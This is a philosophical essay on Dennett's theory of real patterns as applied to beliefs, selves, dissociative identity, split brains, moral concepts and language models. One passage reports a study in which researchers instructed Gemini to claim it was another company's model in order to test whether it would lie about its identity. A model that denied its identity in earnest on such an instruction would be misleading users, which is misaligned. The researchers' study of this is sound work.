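Dennett explains his disagreement with Davidson through an example in which Brown and Jones, who bet on dots in an earlier example, bet on what a woman named Ella will do. Each has worked out an interpretation of her beliefs, desires and intentions. The interpretations are broadly similar but differ in places, because each man idealises her in his own way and counts different parts of her behaviour as noise. Over the years, the two men do equally well in their bets.

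Then Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Suppose that she does. Dennett says this need not mean that Brown understood her better, even though that seems obvious. Jones can attribute his mistake to noise, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether she would order the steak or the lobster. If each man is right in some of their disagreements, and neither can use the cases to improve his interpretation, then being right once does not show that he was closer to the truth. Dennett concludes that there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation gives her real beliefs.

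Suppose Brown and Jones each predict the answers to the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. They agree on 900 and are right about 850 of those. On the other 100, each is right 50 times. Both are then right 90% of the time, and Ella's death is one of the 50 cases that only Brown got right.

Dennett thinks we can rule out some interpretations. If Jones insisted that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil and so didn't mean to die, and then had to invent a reason for her mistake, we could reject his interpretation. Dennett also accepts that signs in Ella's last moments would strongly favour Brown's interpretation, and that someone who had examined her brain closely enough might have found such signs earlier. But that observer would have had to leave the intentional stance to find them.

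The example is more convincing about the weeks before Ella's death than about the death itself. It may well be indeterminate whether she had already made up her mind on Monday. But by the time she picks up the gun, Jones can hardly treat her actions as noise, because they make sense only as steps towards killing herself. If he said that she decided at the last minute, he would be describing an intention that Brown also recognises, and they would disagree only about when she formed it.

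Davidson's thermometers don't fit this case, because equivalent readings in Fahrenheit and Celsius never conflict, whereas Brown and Jones make predictions that can't both come true. A milder kind of indeterminacy is closer to what Davidson had in mind. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at the office and says he left his keycard at home. He might believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just on some flat surface. Many such beliefs would predict his behaviour equally well, and there may be no fact about which he has. Cases like this are common, but Dennett argues only that cases like Ella's are possible, and he gives no actual example of two interpretations that remained equally successful over a long period while disagreeing about something so important.

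If such cases exist, they limit the sense in which beliefs are objective. In *True Believers*, Dennett said that how well the intentional stance works is an objective fact. He can still say this, since the two men's scores don't depend on anyone's opinion, and neither does the failure of an astrologer who makes the same bets. But he has to give up the idea that every question about whether Ella believes or intends something has one correct answer whichever interpretation we use. He accepts that the choice between the two patterns "would indeed be up to the observer".

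However, the observer can use both interpretations. In the example with 1,000 predictions, she can be about 94% confident when they agree, and should offer even odds when they don't. With an ideal code, she needs about 379 bits to record what Ella did, compared with about 469 if she uses only one interpretation. She also has to state the second interpretation, which may take more than the 90 bits she saves, but the saving grows with the number of predictions. By Dennett's measure, the best description of Ella may therefore attribute definite beliefs to her where the interpretations agree and treat her as undecided where they don't. Beliefs would then be objective but sometimes vague, which is a smaller concession than leaving the choice of interpretation to the observer.

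### What would prove Churchland right

Churchland expects neuroscientists to find a pattern so much better than folk psychology that people will abandon the concept of belief for it. Dennett agrees that neuroscientists could in principle predict much of what folk psychologists have to treat as noise. The closer they come to describing every neuron, the fewer errors they will make, but their description will also get closer to the bit map and become too long for anyone to use.

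Dennett says that Churchland needs a general and robust way of describing people that is more valuable than the intentional stance, so greater accuracy alone is not enough. He admits that there might be one, but offers to bet against it. Without one, he thinks that calls to give up beliefs will have as little effect as calls to give up tables and chairs.

For example, suppose neuroscientists discovered twenty quantities that a cheap device could measure from across a room. Someone with the readings could predict quarrels, purchases and broken promises months ahead, better and faster than by asking what people believe. Suppose also that people who seem to share a belief usually had quite different readings, so that nobody could identify the belief with any combination of the quantities. Most people would then have good reason to use the readings instead, and Churchland's main prediction would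 have come true.

Even this might not show that beliefs never existed. Dennett refused to call Jones's simple bar code an illusion just because Brown had found a more accurate pattern in the same dots. By that standard, the old pattern in human behaviour would still be real after people had lost interest in it. To refute Dennett, Churchland would need to show that attributing beliefs adds nothing to some description that is at least as simple, or that it never predicted much. Researchers could show the second by finding that people predict behaviour just as well by assuming that others will do what they usually do.

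Phlogiston failed the first of these tests. Chemists found that burning is a reaction with oxygen. This account is no more complicated than the idea that burning bodies give off phlogiston, and it also explains why metals gain weight when they burn, so adding phlogiston to it gained nothing. Chemists dropped the substance but kept the pattern it had helped them notice, that burning and rusting are similar processes. Dennett can defend beliefs without defending phlogiston because he does not say that beliefs are a substance, or even separate things in the head, and because nobody has yet found an equally simple description of people that predicts their behavior as well. Beliefs as Fodor conceives them are more vulnerable, since neuroscientists could look for his formulae and fail to find them.

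### Do language models have beliefs?

Language models, the computer programs behind chatbots, learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. They are an unusual test for theories of belief because they talk much as people do and researchers can examine every step of their calculations.

Some critics say that a language model can't have beliefs because it is only predicting the next word. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this would be an objection only if explaining what the model writes by next-word prediction competed with explaining it by beliefs. They add that the critics' explanation fits whatever the model writes, so we can't use it to predict what the model will write. If we instead say that a model knows how to work out what people believe, we can predict that it will succeed at many related tasks. Their argument is similar to Dennett's reply to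 Churchland.

Other critics emphasise the models' strange mistakes. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash and a surgeon then says that the boy is her son. Models have answered that the surgeon is the boy's mother even when the riddle is changed so that the mother dies instead. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to people who, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, answer "two" without noticing that the question should name Noah. They think that isolated failures prove little, and that we may tentatively attribute beliefs to language models if we don't take this to imply consciousness. They add that on an account as undemanding as Dennett's, even simple chatbots may have beliefs, which some philosophers would consider an objection to the account.

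In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes that researchers look for beliefs and goals in a system's internal workings. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the system might have the goal of killing humans, have the goal of not killing them, or merely be considering what would happen if someone killed them. Chalmers hopes for "thought logging", in which another program would keep a running list of such states. For a chess program, the list might record the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

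Chalmers classes Dennett with philosophers who interpret people only from their behaviour, an approach that he says has gradually fallen out of favour. But he agrees with Dennett that a system can have beliefs without a language of thought. He also accepts that the Churchlands may be right to call belief and desire crude categories, but he proposes that scientists refine these categories instead of eliminating folk psychology. For example, a thermostat may have no beliefs, but it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, and he would count both as "generalized" attitudes.

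Researchers have already found some states that look like beliefs. Chalmers describes a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on Othello. They could read from its internal activity whether there was a black piece on a particular square. When they changed the activity to indicate a white piece, the network chose moves that better suited a white piece. This comes closer to what Fodor expects than anything in Dennett's frames, because a particular internal state carries the information and affects what the network does. However, the evidence comes from one small network and one game, and the state need not resemble a sentence.

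The results are less tidy in larger models. Meng and colleagues located the part of a language model that seemed most important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and altered it so that the model produced "Rome" instead. The altered model also advised travellers to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Somebody who believed that the tower was in Rome would do both, so the alteration affected more than one sentence but fell short of changing a belief.

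Linguists have had a related argument about grammar. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald hold that the structures linguists describe are real patterns in both people and language models, even if no circuit in either corresponds to them. In a commentary, Nefdt and Ladyman asked whether the patterns are in the language or in the head, and whether this account reverses Dennett's idea. In the Game of Life, a simple rule produces complicated patterns, whereas Futrell and Mahowald use a tidy theory to describe a messy system. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply that belief is a better comparison than the Game of Life. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never thought about it. Probably nothing in their heads consistently corresponds to that belief, but attributing it to them helps us predict what they will say.

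They are right that real patterns don't require a simple rule underneath, as Dennett's second set of frames also shows. The moon example is weaker, because Fodor could say that people store formulae about what the moon is made of and work out the rest when someone asks. The comparison also assumes Dennett's view of belief, so it won't persuade a linguist who shares Fodor's.

The greatest difficulty in applying Dennett's account to language models may be that their beliefs seem to change so easily. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who adopt a version of his account, tried to make Google's model Gemini lie about its identity. In the instructions that precede a conversation, they told it that it was Qwen, another company's model. But they found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen, and concluded that the instruction had probably changed what it believed.

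Gemini might have been obeying its instructions. The researchers doubt this because telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen, or to play much less plausible characters, did not have the same effect. They also gave it roles to play in scenarios from an honesty test, and when they told it to stop roleplaying and describe itself, it almost always said it was Gemini. The same model can therefore deny being Gemini either because it is playing a part or because, as far as anyone can predict from its behaviour, it believes it is something else.

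Smith and colleagues give two further reasons why beliefs are harder to attribute to language models than to animals. We can usually guess that an animal wants food or safety and infer its beliefs from its actions, but nobody is sure what, if anything, a language model wants. We can also catch a person in a lie when her actions contradict her words. A model that only produces text has no other actions to compare with what it says, although one that writes and runs software does.

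Chalmers suggests treating answers that depend on the wording of a question as what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing, which also occurs in people. We can use Dennett's criterion to measure how close such a case is to full belief. If telling Gemini once that it is Qwen lets us predict its answers to fifty later questions, then attributing that belief to it for the length of the conversation makes our description of its answers much shorter. If its answers changed with every rewording, we would have to list them one by one, and attributing the belief would not shorten the description. People's beliefs usually last from one conversation to the next, so we can describe someone once and use the description for years, but we may have to describe a language model again whenever the context changes.

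## Whether selves are fictions or real patterns

When we attribute a belief, we attribute it to someone. If Ella wants milk and believes that the shop closes at six, we expect her to hurry only because we assume that the same person has both the desire and the belief. In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, which grew out of remarks at a 1983 symposium, Dennett argued that a self is an abstract point around which we organise our interpretation of a person, much as a physicist organises the behaviour of a chair around its centre of gravity.

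A centre of gravity is only an abstract point, so it can jump from one place to another without passing through the points in between. A water pitcher's does this when someone sticks a piece of gum on the handle. Dennett says that even if an engine's centre of gravity happened to follow the same path as one iron atom in its crankshaft, it would be a mistake to think that the centre was the atom. He thinks a neuroscientist who hoped to find the self in some cell of the hippocampus would be making the same mistake.

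Selves are more complicated than centres of gravity, so Dennett also compares them to characters in novels. Readers can infer that Sherlock Holmes has two nostrils, but there is no answer to whether he has a mole on his left shoulder blade. If readers asked John Updike what his character Rabbit Angstrom was like as a young basketball player, Updike could write another novel to tell them, but he would be making up the answer, not revealing something he already knew. Dennett thinks people likewise make themselves more definite as they respond to events and reinterpret their pasts, although they can't undo what has already happened. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he compares this storytelling to a spider spinning its web, because people do it without having to plan it.

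### A novel with nobody behind it

Dennett argues that not every fictional character depends on a real self in the way that Ishmael depends on Herman Melville. He imagines a machine that writes novels and stipulates that it is not conscious. Its designers give it plenty of information and a partly random way of starting a story, but they don't decide what it will write. When they turn it on, it prints "Call me Gilbert", followed by what reads like Gilbert's autobiography. Readers can work out what Gilbert is like and form expectations about the next chapter, although no self invented him.

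Dennett then puts the computer on wheels and gives it a television camera. The computer still tells Gilbert's story, but the story now matches what happens to the robot. If you hit the robot with a baseball bat, the story soon includes someone who looks like you hitting Gilbert. If the robot gets locked in a closet, it calls for help, and whoever lets it out receives a thank-you note signed "Love, Gilbert". The computer still doesn't know what it is doing. Dennett says a brain doesn't either, yet it too produces a story about a character whose adventures match those of a body.

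In *Making sense of ourselves*, Baker finds it implausible that brains generate selves in this way. She thinks Dennett hides the difficulty by using "us" ambiguously, sometimes for real human beings and sometimes not. In *The Self as Narrator*, Velleman (2009) notes that creating oneself sounds paradoxical, like a rabbit pulling himself out of a hat.

Dennett can avoid the paradox by saying that human beings tell the stories and that selves are what the stories are about. A human being is an organism, which exists before it tells any stories, so nothing has to create itself. But then the organism, not the story, presumably makes today's speaker the same human being as yesterday's. Baker argues that self-narrative views can't stand alone as accounts of personal identity, and Dennett could agree without giving up his account of selves.

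To write a passable autobiography, the novel-writing machine needs information about people, which its designers presumably got from people with selves. The example therefore shows that a character can lack an author, but not that there could be characters in a world that never contained any selves. Dennett needs that second claim too, because the first human selves had no earlier ones to copy.

To fill the gap, Dennett adapts a speculation by the psychologist Julian Jaynes. Early humans who could speak but weren't yet conscious got into the habit of asking one another for help. One of them once asked a question when nobody else was there, heard it, and found himself answering. Speaking aloud had passed the problem from a part of his brain that couldn't solve it to a part that could. People later learned to do this silently. Dennett admits that this account is speculative. Even if it is true,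 the account explains why people talk to themselves better than it explains why they talk about a single character.

### A fiction that can be real

In "The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity", Dennett calls the self "a theorist's fiction" and denies that centres of gravity are real things in addition to atoms. But in *Real Patterns* he treats centres of gravity as real because they are useful abstract objects. If selves are like centres of gravity, this implies that selves are real too, so the two papers seem to conflict.

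Part of the conflict is about the word "fiction". In *Artifactual selves*, a reply to Baker, Dennett (2016) says that a theorist's fiction such as the Equator is an abstraction, not an illusion. A sailor who says she crossed the Equator on Monday may be telling the truth. Dennett compares selves to dollars, poems and software, which have no material of their own but depend on material things to carry them.

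The two versions of Gilbert explain the difference between Ella and Sherlock Holmes. While the computer sits in a laboratory, the character of Gilbert only helps readers make sense of some printed pages. Once the computer is on wheels, the same character also helps them predict what a robot will do. By the criterion in *Real Patterns*, the stationary computer's Gilbert is a pattern only in a text, while the robot's Gilbert is also a pattern in events. Human selves are like the robot's Gilbert, which would exist as a pattern even if nobody read the story, because the robot's movements would still have a shorter description.

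However, people's stories about themselves are often partly false. Dennett says that we all sometimes confabulate, retelling our lives with little attention to the truth. Suppose a man sincerely tells everyone that he is generous but never lends anyone anything. The character in his story is generous, but the one that best predicts his behaviour is stingy. Only the stingy character is a real pattern, though that pattern includes his habit of calling himself generous. Dennett's two papers are compatible if the self is the centre of the most predictive account of a person, but not if it is the main character of whatever story that person tells.

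Sebo (2013), in *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*, proposes a change that fits this conclusion. He thinks Dennett's comparison of the self to a centre of gravity is good, but that Dennett does not make full use of it because he makes the self a centre of *narrative* gravity. If we treat the self as a centre of psychological gravity instead, we can count the man's stinginess as part of him whether or not a story mentions it.

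Many people may want a self to be more than a pattern. Gładziejewski thinks philosophers who accept the same facts about the brain can disagree about whether selves exist because some require a self to be a lasting substance, such as a soul. He imagines pausing the Game of Life and swapping two live cells of one glider with two of another. When the game resumes, it runs exactly as it would have without the swap. Nothing on the grid can settle whether each glider is still the one that was there before. The philosopher Derek Parfit similarly argued that physical and psychological continuity come in degrees, and that there is no further fact about whether someone is the same person. Gładziejewski concludes that selves are real as patterns but not as substances.

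### Mary and Sally

If a self is a point around which a story holds together, the story of one human body might hold together better around two. In the 1980s, therapists in North America reported a rapidly growing number of patients with multiple personality disorder, now called dissociative identity disorder. Humphrey and Dennett (1989), in *Speaking for Our Selves*, cite 200 reported cases up to 1980 and 4,000 known to be in treatment when they wrote. Dennett and Nicholas Humphrey, a psychologist, attended a conference of these therapists and met several patients.

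They describe a typical patient, Mary, whose case is partly a reconstruction. She is in her early thirties and suffers from depression and gaps in her memory. She finds clothes in her closet that she can't remember buying, and the handwriting in her diary changes from one entry to the next. When her doctor hypnotises her, she smiles flirtatiously, introduces herself as Sally and calls Mary a wimp. Over the next year, other characters appear, including an angry one called Hatey. The characters claim to know most of what Mary does, but Mary knows of them only by hearsay. The doctor traces the split to sexual abuse by her stepfather when she was a child.

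To explain how this could happen, Humphrey and Dennett compare a person to a country. Nobody in Washington is the self of the United States, which has many agencies that work fairly independently. But a country needs a head of state to represent it to other countries, and they think a person similarly needs a "Head of Mind" to speak for her. On their account, a child develops several possible versions of herself and gradually elects one, influenced by parents and friends, but in Mary's case no version ever won decisively.

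We can use Dennett's criterion to ask how many selves Mary has. Suppose we record her answers to 1,000 risky invitations, and she accepts half of them. If we describe her as one person and find no order in her answers, the record takes 1,000 bits. Now suppose there are two characters, Mary, who accepts 10% of invitations, and Sally, who accepts 90%, and each is in charge half the time. If we know who is in charge, an ideal code needs only about 469 bits for the answers. We also have to record when they change places, which takes another 141 bits if it happens about once every fifty invitations. The total is 610 bits, which leaves 390 in which to describe the second character. But if they change places more than about once every eight invitations, recording the changes takes more bits than it saves.

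The calculation would be the same for a man who is timid when sober and reckless when drunk, and nobody thinks that he has two selves. The difference is memory, since we can use one list of friends, debts and past events to predict him in both states, but we need two lists if Sally doesn't remember what happened to Mary. Humphrey and Dennett accordingly require that real multiple selves have access to one another's memories only indirectly, as different people do. But they report that a patient's personalities share general knowledge, and that newly learned motor skills carried over from one personality to another in tests. Since memories can overlap to any degree, there may be no definite number of selves, just as there may be no fact about exactly what Ella believes.

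Therapists may have created many of these selves by suggestion. The Bactra Review raises the question of how Humphrey and Dennett would respond to the psychologist Nicholas Spanos, who thought that patients learn to act as if they had several selves. Humphrey and Dennett hold that a self created by a therapist would be just as real as any other. Dennett's criterion partly supports them, because it applies to data regardless of their origin. But they also found little evidence of the other personalities outside the clinic. Many patients had families and jobs, yet in case after case nobody around them had noticed anything very peculiar before the diagnosis. If Sally appears only in the doctor's office, we can describe the rest of Mary's life at least as well with one self that has a poor memory. Humphrey and Dennett say that selves exist primarily to handle social interactions, so by their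 account a self that only a doctor meets is very limited.

### A pencil in a bag

Surgeons have divided some patients' brains by cutting the corpus callosum, which connects the two hemispheres. Dennett describes experiments by the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga in which such patients put their left hand into a closed bag and tried to name the object inside. The nerves from the left hand lead to the right hemisphere, but the left hemisphere usually controls speech. The hemisphere that controlled speech therefore lacked the information needed to name the object.

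Some patients found a way around this. If the object was a pencil, the right hemisphere would make the left hand press the point hard into the palm. Pain signals go to both hemispheres, so the left hemisphere learned that the object was sharp and began guessing aloud. The right hemisphere would then signal whether the guesses were getting closer, for example by smiling, until the patient named the pencil.

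During the experiment, the best prediction comes from attributing different beliefs to the two hemispheres. Dennett thinks we can make sense of some such cases only by supposing that there are two selves. But he also says these patients normally seem as unified as anyone else. Over a whole week, it is probably shorter to describe one person and add that she can't directly name unseen objects she touches with her left hand. Dennett's criterion may therefore yield two selves for an hour of experiments and one for the week that contains it. This isn't a contradiction, because the data are different, but it means there may be no single answer to how many selves the patient has.

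When the pencil presses into the patient's palm, either one subject feels pain or two do, and many people would find it hard to accept that the number depends on how much of her life we are describing. Dennett's criterion settles the number only if subjects of experience are selves in his sense. He would need a separate argument to show that there are no other subjects to count.

### People who do not live their lives as stories

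The philosopher Galen Strawson, in *Against Narrativity* (2004), denies that everyone experiences life as a story or ought to. He distinguishes two kinds of people. Diachronic people feel that the self they are now was there in the past and will be there in the future. Episodic people lack this feeling, though they remember their pasts and know that they are the same human beings as before. Strawson says that he is Episodic and has no sense of his life as a narrative. He also argues that people who keep retelling their pasts tend to change the facts, and may understand themselves less well as a result. Hiller, in *Why Narratives Can't Create Selves*, likewise thinks that many philosophers overrate the power of narratives.

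Strawson's experience is evidence against Dennett's claim that we all try to make our material "cohere into a single good story". Dennett might answer that Strawson tells such a story without noticing, since people often don't know what their brains are doing. That could be true, but if Dennett treated every denial as more storytelling, nothing could count against his claim.

Dennett would do better to admit that some people do not turn their lives into stories. A chair needs no story to have a centre of gravity, and an Episodic person's friends can still predict her from her tastes, opinions and habits. Gładziejewski distinguishes two ways the brain models itself. Over short periods, it represents a body that is located here and feels hungry now, and over longer periods, it represents someone with goals, memories and social roles. An Episodic person certainly has the short-term model, and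 may use the long-term one without feeling that it describes a single lasting self.

### Who has to keep a promise

If the self were only a story, with no effect on what people do, it would be hard to explain how anyone keeps a promise. Ismael (2006) suggests in *Saving the Baby* that Dennett sometimes comes close to this view. Dennett often compares the mind to a termite colony, which builds elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan of the whole. On this picture, independent parts of the brain control behaviour, and the "I" in charge is only a story the brain produces.

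Ismael compares a person instead to a ship that steers by a map. The crew take readings and plot the ship's position, someone or something compares it with the destination and chooses a course, and the crew carry out the orders. A computer could choose the course, and no member of the crew would need to know where the ship was. But if the map were wrong, the ship would go the wrong way. Similarly, a person's model of herself can guide her behaviour without a little captain inside her head.

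A ship can steer by its present position alone, so Ismael asks why people also keep a record of their pasts. She answers that the record lets them make promises, take on commitments and carry out long plans. If a woman borrows £50 in March and promises to repay it in June, she has to remember the promise in June and let it affect what she does, but she doesn't need a soul to do this. Ismael acknowledges that Dennett sometimes agrees with her, and quotes a passage from *Consciousness Explained* in which he says people use reminders and rehearsal to stick to unpleasant or long-term projects.

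Promising can also make a self more definite. Before the woman promised, there may have been no fact about whether she would repay the money by June. Her promise gives her a reason to repay it and the lender a reason to expect it. Ismael makes a similar point about the US Supreme Court, which has not made a decision until its spokesperson announces one, so the announcement helps to create the decision it reports.

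Responsibility is harder to assign when one body seems to have several selves. Suppose Sally borrowed the £50 and Mary doesn't remember it. Humphrey and Dennett similarly ask whether every adult personality should have a vote. They don't answer directly, but they say that these personalities generally know they are not people, even though they are "as real as any self could be". This suggests that debts and votes should belong to the human being, while blame should depend on what the self in charge knew. The lender could then ask Mary for his money without accusing her of bad faith. An Episodic person would also owe her debts, even if she felt that an earlier self had borrowed the money.

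This account does not fit with the idea that someone deserves to suffer because an unchanging inner self chose to do wrong. If Parfit is right that psychological continuity comes in degrees, an old man may deserve less blame for what he did at twenty than for what he did last week, although it may still be fair to make him pay for the damage.

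## Whether values form a pattern

A borrower who promises to repay £50 becomes easier to predict, but saying that she *ought* to repay it isn't a prediction, since she may owe the money and never pay. Sellars thought that no definition in scientific terms could reproduce this "ought", so values are probably a harder case for the theory of real patterns than beliefs or selves.

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett holds that there were reasons in nature long before any creature could state one. Some moths, for example, have eye-like spots on their wings because the spots startle birds, though no moth has ever thought of this reason. People can state reasons, ask one another for them and reject them. Dennett thinks culture has also given us goals that we often put ahead of spreading our genes.

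Dennett is wary of drawing moral conclusions directly from facts about evolution. He uses the term "greedy reductionism" for trying to explain too much too quickly by skipping the levels in between, and he thinks attempts to derive ethics from biology have often made this mistake. He still thinks that "is" bears on "ought", because ethics has to rest on an understanding of human nature, including what people might want to become.

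Dennett also doubts that any moral theory can give people a workable way to make decisions. He imagines a philosophy department that offers one fellowship and receives 250,000 applications. The judges can't read them all before the deadline, so they have to use rough tests and stop somewhere. Moral decisions are similar because nobody can work out all the consequences of an act. People rely on simple considerations, such as that they would be breaking a promise, to end a discussion that could otherwise go on for ever. We could compare these considerations to Jones's bar code, which is wrong more often than Brown's pattern but much quicker to use. This comparison goes further than Dennett does. In his book he explains why people have norms and how they use them, but he does not apply his test for real patterns to kindness or goodness.

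### The foreman and his apprentices

Suppose a foreman enjoys humiliating new apprentices in front of the other workers. He sincerely thinks that it toughens them up. In fact, it is cruel and does them no good. People use the word "values" for three different things in this story:

- *What someone wants.* The foreman wants to see the apprentices squirm.
- *What someone judges to be good.* He thinks the humiliation is good for them, and would defend it in another workshop where he wasn't there to enjoy it.
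- *What is good.* The humiliation is not good, whatever he wants or thinks.

The foreman's desire is a real pattern if any belief or desire is. Someone who attributes it to him can predict that he will wait for an audience before picking on the next apprentice and be annoyed if she laughs.

Judgements about what is good also leave a record, in people's praise, blame, punishments and arguments. If a rule for when people call an act cruel is shorter than a list of their verdicts and still predicts most of them, their judgements contain a pattern.

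It is less clear how to apply Dennett's test to what is good, because the test needs data. We can record what the foreman did, how the apprentices felt and what everybody said about it, but we can't separately record whether it was wrong. Anyone who thinks goodness or cruelty itself is a real pattern must therefore find it in the non-moral facts about acts and their effects, or show that a pattern in people's wants or judgements is enough.

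### How a child learns the word "cruel"

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue that there must be a pattern in the non-moral facts. They are arguing against moral particularists, who deny that any true general principles connect such facts with moral verdicts. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, explains their argument and criticises it. Applied to cruelty, it has five steps:

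1. A child hears adults call a limited number of acts cruel.
2. She goes on to apply the word to new acts, and other speakers mostly agree with her.
3. She can't have learned every case separately, because there is no end of possible cases and she has had only a few years to learn.
4. The best explanation is that cruel acts have something in common, which she has learned to recognise.
5. Cruel acts therefore share a feature that someone could in principle describe in non-moral terms.

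The feature that cruel acts share may be enormously complex. It may also be disjunctive, meaning that every cruel act has at least one of several features but no single one belongs to them all. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that games had nothing in common except overlapping similarities. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that games still share the property of having at least one of the features that make up those similarities.

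They also appeal to how people revise their moral verdicts. We may think an action wrong because it breaks a promise, change our minds when we learn that it saved a life, and change them back when we learn that many more people died as a result. Each change follows new non-moral information. People also expect one another to explain different verdicts by pointing to different facts. If someone opposes contraception because it is unnatural, others ask why he does not object to spectacles. If acts that deserve the same moral word were related only at random, the three philosophers argue, it would be incredible that speakers apply the word so consistently.

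We can restate part of this argument in terms of compression. Suppose we describe acts by a hundred yes-or-no facts, such as whether anyone was hurt and whether the victim had agreed. There are about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations, so a list with one verdict for each would take about 10<sup>30</sup> bits. A human brain has perhaps 10<sup>15</sup> connections between neurons. Even if each connection could store a hundred bits, the brain could hold only 10<sup>17</sup> bits. A person who could give a definite verdict on any of these acts must therefore be using something at least ten trillion times shorter than the list.

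This makes it hard to deny that a competent speaker's verdicts are compressible. But the shortest description of them may have to describe the speaker as well as the acts. Tsu makes a similar objection on behalf of the philosopher John McDowell, who suggests that our response to the acts may be what unites them. Tsu's example is an elderly man in colourful clothes who dances in front of his aged parents. Many Chinese people would recognise this as filial piety. A foreigner could notice everything that several such dances had in common and still not know why the word "piety" applied.

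Tsu also objects that nobody has managed to state the feature that all games or all cruel acts share, which would be surprising if the feature were simple enough for a child to learn. But children learn to speak grammatically long before they can state any rules of grammar, and linguists still disagree about some of those rules. Our failure to state a rule is therefore only weak evidence that we don't follow one.

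He objects to disjunctive features because they are too easy to find. The word "jade" applies to two quite different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and it is trivial to say that every piece of jade is one or the other. But Dennett's test depends on how long the list of alternatives is compared with the number of cases it covers. The jade list has only two entries and covers every piece, including those not yet found, so it is very useful to a jeweller. A list of every act that anyone has called cruel would be useless for judging the next one. The learnability argument shows that speakers have something better than a list of past cases, but not that they have anything as short as the list for jade.

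### What cruel acts have in common

Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes instead of stating facts. Some of them divide the meaning of a word such as "cruel" into a plain description of certain acts and disapproval of acts that fit it. In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), McDowell doubts that we can always separate such a description from the disapproval.

He accepts that two acts can't differ in value unless they differ in some other respect, a relation that philosophers call supervenience. But he points out that this does not guarantee that we can group cruel acts together in non-moral terms. However many cruel acts we list, we may have to understand the word "cruel" to see why they belong together. Philosophers now call this the claim that values are "shapeless".

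Väyrynen (2014), in *Shapelessness in Context*, quotes an example from Margaret Little, another philosopher who defends the claim. It might be cruel to kick a dog, to tease a sensitive person or to forget to invite someone to a party. It is not cruel to cause pain during a spinal tap, in which a doctor draws fluid from a patient's back with a needle. Suppose that we try to find a definition that gets all four cases right:

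- *A cruel act causes pain.* This wrongly includes the spinal tap.
- *A cruel act causes pain that doesn't benefit the one who feels it.* This excludes the spinal tap, but it includes beating someone in a race that he badly wanted to win.
- *A cruel act causes such pain, and the person who does it either enjoys the pain or is indifferent to it.* This excludes a winner who feels sorry for the loser. But the host who forgot the invitation did not enjoy her friend's pain or even know about it. If she was cruel, it was because she gave him too little thought.

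The phrase "too little" brings back a moral standard. We could replace it with a non-moral one by saying that she gave him less thought than people in her community usually give their friends. But by this definition, the first people who called bear-baiting cruel were misusing the word, because they wanted people to show more concern for bears than was usual. Most people today would say that they were right. We could instead refer to the concern that people would show if they were calm and knew all the facts. That may come closer, but it defines cruelty partly by how people would respond, as McDowell's followers expect.

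None of this proves that every definition will fail. Väyrynen says he has found no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature, and that McDowell claims only to remove a prejudice against it. The strongest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone explicitly defend is that values may be shapeless for all we know.

Dennett's test does not require a perfect definition, however. Suppose competent speakers consider 1,000 acts and call half of them cruel. Listing their verdicts takes 1,000 bits. If our third definition agrees with them 80% of the time, an ideal code can record its errors in about 722 bits. If a more complicated definition agrees 95% of the time, the code needs about 286. Each definition captures a pattern in the verdicts if stating it takes fewer bits than it saves. McDowell denies only that there must be a non-moral way to pick out *exactly* the cruel acts. He could be right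 even if non-moral descriptions pick them out fairly well.

Tsu describes research on concepts that supports this possibility, although he uses it against Jackson, Pettit and Smith. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people identify robins as birds more quickly than they identify penguins as birds. This suggests that they learn the features of typical birds rather than a feature that every bird has. The philosopher John Horty similarly thinks that understanding a concept means knowing generalisations with exceptions, such as that birds fly, and knowing when they fail. Tsu points out that Jackson, Pettit and Smith can't accept features with exceptions, because they would then concede that cruel acts may have no feature in common. Dennett can easily accept such features, since he calls the exceptions noise.

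### Predicting a word without understanding its point

McDowell illustrates his claim with an outsider who tries to predict how a community will use one of its moral words. If the word had a separable descriptive part, the outsider could learn to apply it correctly without trying to understand why the community admires or condemns the acts it describes. McDowell finds it implausible that this would always be possible. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, examines this thought experiment and the replies to it.

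R. M. Hare, the non-cognitivist who best fits McDowell's description, saw no difficulty. He thought a hard-bitten man who doesn't admire kindness can still recognise the qualities that people call kind, and can predict that they will call someone with very similar qualities kind too. Blomberg answers that Hare needs to show, but only assumes, that the man can pick out those qualities and judge what is similar to them in purely descriptive terms.

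Bernard Williams thought an outsider could predict the use of such a word without sharing the community's values, but only by imagining the point of those values. Blomberg doesn't think either side has an argument that would persuade someone who doesn't share its intuitions. He places the burden of proof on Hare, because Hare's claim covers every moral concept and McDowell needs only one exception.

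Both may be partly right, judging by the figures for the 1,000 acts. An outsider who knows a rough definition of cruelty will predict which acts people call cruel much better than chance. But he will do better on some acts, such as leaving a colleague's name off a birthday card, if he can imagine being the colleague. The intentional stance requires something similar, since we have to work out what other people care about but need not care about it ourselves. Whether a predictor unlike us, such as an AI system, would have to form the concept of cruelty is a separate question.

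Simon Blackburn, a non-cognitivist, accepts that some concepts are shapeless. He sees no reason, for example, to expect one feature that unites everything people find funny. But he thinks that "cruel" and "courageous" do have a descriptive shape, because people can guide one another with such words only if they know roughly what kind of act the words describe. Words with a shape are also easier to teach. This argument gives us some reason to expect a rough shape, but not an exact one, since a word with many exceptions can still be useful.

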